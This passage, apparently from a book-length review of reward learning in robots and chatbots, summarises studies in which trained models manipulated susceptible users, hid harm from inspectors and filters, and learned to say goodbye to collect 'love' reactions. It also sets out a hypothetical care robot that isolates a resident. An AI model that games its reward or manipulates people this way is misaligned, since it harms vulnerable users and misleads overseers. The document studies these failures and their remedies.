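| Always be honest | 79.0% |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 80.2% |

Targeting susceptible users raises approval by just over one percentage point, but a learner that can tell them apart from other users will tend to discover this strategy. Inspectors may miss it, because if they read 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none involves a susceptible user.

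The experiment shows less about how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the rules for the simulated feedback and chose situations where they expected trouble. They call the set-up for the advice conversations unrealistic. They did not train on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but misleading someone about code is less serious than encouraging an addiction.

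### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked. Even without the safeguard, a model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

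The second safeguard used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that looked harmful from the training data. The group tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the obvious harm, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

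When the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. This is harder to detect than the lie, because users who were lied to would soon discover that they had no ticket, but users talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking had failed.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so an inspector could not rely on it to identify which users the model was targeting.

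### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a similar idea on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, to a reply, but they do so for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot on a weighted sum of that estimate and scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared these versions on at least a million user messages each.

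| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

A chatbot trained on the hearts that users add to replies learned to end conversations, because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant one. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have a heart. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, but the versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The mall robot, which is rewarded for goodbyes and thank-yous, could learn the same shortcut.

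The 28% increase, from a baseline of one heart per thousand replies, amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. About 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye", or 74 for every extra heart. Some of those farewells were surely appropriate, and the chatbot's more cheerful tone also contributed to the extra hearts.

This is weaker evidence of manipulation than the simulated experiment, because the chatbot exploited a habit people already had and did not need to change what they wanted. But the users and their reactions were real, and the largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, which are close to what a companion robot would do.

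Han and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they did not see the repetitive farewells, although "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as at baseline. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that the chatbot could still say goodbye at the right moment. They have not tested this, and it would work only if the chatbot could not raise the helpfulness score with a similar trick.

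### No field evidence from robots so far

No field study seems to have documented a robot that learned to manipulate the people who scored it. This is only slightly reassuring, because few learning robots could have done so. The Osaka greeting robot had four actions, and the mall guide could change only its speed and wordiness. Such robots also learn from hundreds or thousands of encounters, compared with the million examples behind the chatbot's hearts. Researchers might also miss manipulation, because manipulated people might say they were satisfied.

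A robot whose speech comes from a language model already trained on user approval may manipulate people from its first conversation, without having to learn manipulation itself. It may also have more information about its listener than a chatbot does. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them individually. A companion robot rewarded for engagement, as Tega partly was, could detect that its owner is old, lives alone and rarely has visitors.

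### Whose preferences should the reward serve?

A machine that can change what a person wants poses a problem even if it can measure those wants perfectly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and the choice is even harder if the assistant had soothed her worries about her health because a relaxed Alice is easier to satisfy.

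Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. The reward R_θ depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world, so a designer has to choose which θ to use when scoring each action. Three obvious choices are the person's initial state of mind, the current one at each step, and the one at the end.

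A simple example can be used to compare the choices. Its arithmetic follows an example by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose a care-home resident wants to see more of her friends. Each day, her companion robot can either encourage her to join them for lunch or keep her company in her room. At first, she would score a day in her room −1. After one such day, she comes to prefer the robot's company and would score every day in her room +1, including the first. She would score encouragement 0 both before and after this change. The table shows the total score for keeping her in her room.

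| Preferences used to score each day | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | What the reward permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −1 | −2 | −5 | The robot always encourages her to go out |
| Current | −1 | 0 | 3 | The robot isolates her if it plans at least three days ahead |
| Later | 1 | 2 | 5 | The robot isolates her from the first day |

Under a reward based on her current preferences, the robot loses one point on the first day and gains one on every day after that, even though such a reward seems respectful because it always reflects what she wants that day. If this continued indefinitely, the return would be −1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is positive for any discount factor γ above 0.5, including the usual values for robots that take turns with people. A reward based on her later preferences is worse still, since it leaves out her original objection completely, and she would truthfully tell an inspector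 that she was satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues class recommendation systems and TAMER, the method that trained Nexi, as methods that use current preferences. They liken the usual way of training language models to using later preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

Serving initial preferences can do harm in other stories, though it looks safest in this one. If a recently bereaved resident asks to be left alone, a robot that serves only her initial wishes would keep isolating her after she began to miss her friends. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain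 one even after he has come to hate it.

A harmful change of mind and a welcome one can have the same mathematical structure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this structure alone may not be enough to determine which preferences deserve priority, so someone has to make a moral judgement about each case.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to shorten the period over which the machine plans, as TAMER's discount factor of zero does. A robot that looked only one day ahead and used current preferences would encourage the resident to go out, because the first day in her room loses a point. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, a machine that uses current preferences will earn more reward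 by causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

But planning only a short way ahead also has dangers. Misleading headlines attract clicks now but reduce trust later, so a system that ignores long-term effects will choose them, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid them. A short horizon also makes a tutor less useful, because much of its teaching benefits students later.

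Another approach is to score the robot by the preferences people would have had without it. This allows for natural changes, such as recovering from grief. But someone has to estimate how a person would have changed without the robot, and the robot gets no credit for helping her change in ways she would not have managed alone. A stricter version forbids the robot to alter how people's preferences develop. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the best policy under that rule is to do nothing.

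They also propose a rule that permits influence as long as no version of the person would object. For every state of mind θ that the person could reach, the policy π must earn at least as much expected reward as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

This rule stops the companion robot from isolating the resident, because her original self would give that a negative score. But the rule allows fewer actions as a person's possible selves disagree more, so it could also forbid the robot to mention lunch if the resident could ever reach a state of mind in which she would rather not hear about it.

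Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A nurse may persuade a reluctant resident to come to lunch, and the resident may be glad to have gone. Banning all influence would prevent a robot from doing the same and rule out most of what people want from a tutor or therapist.
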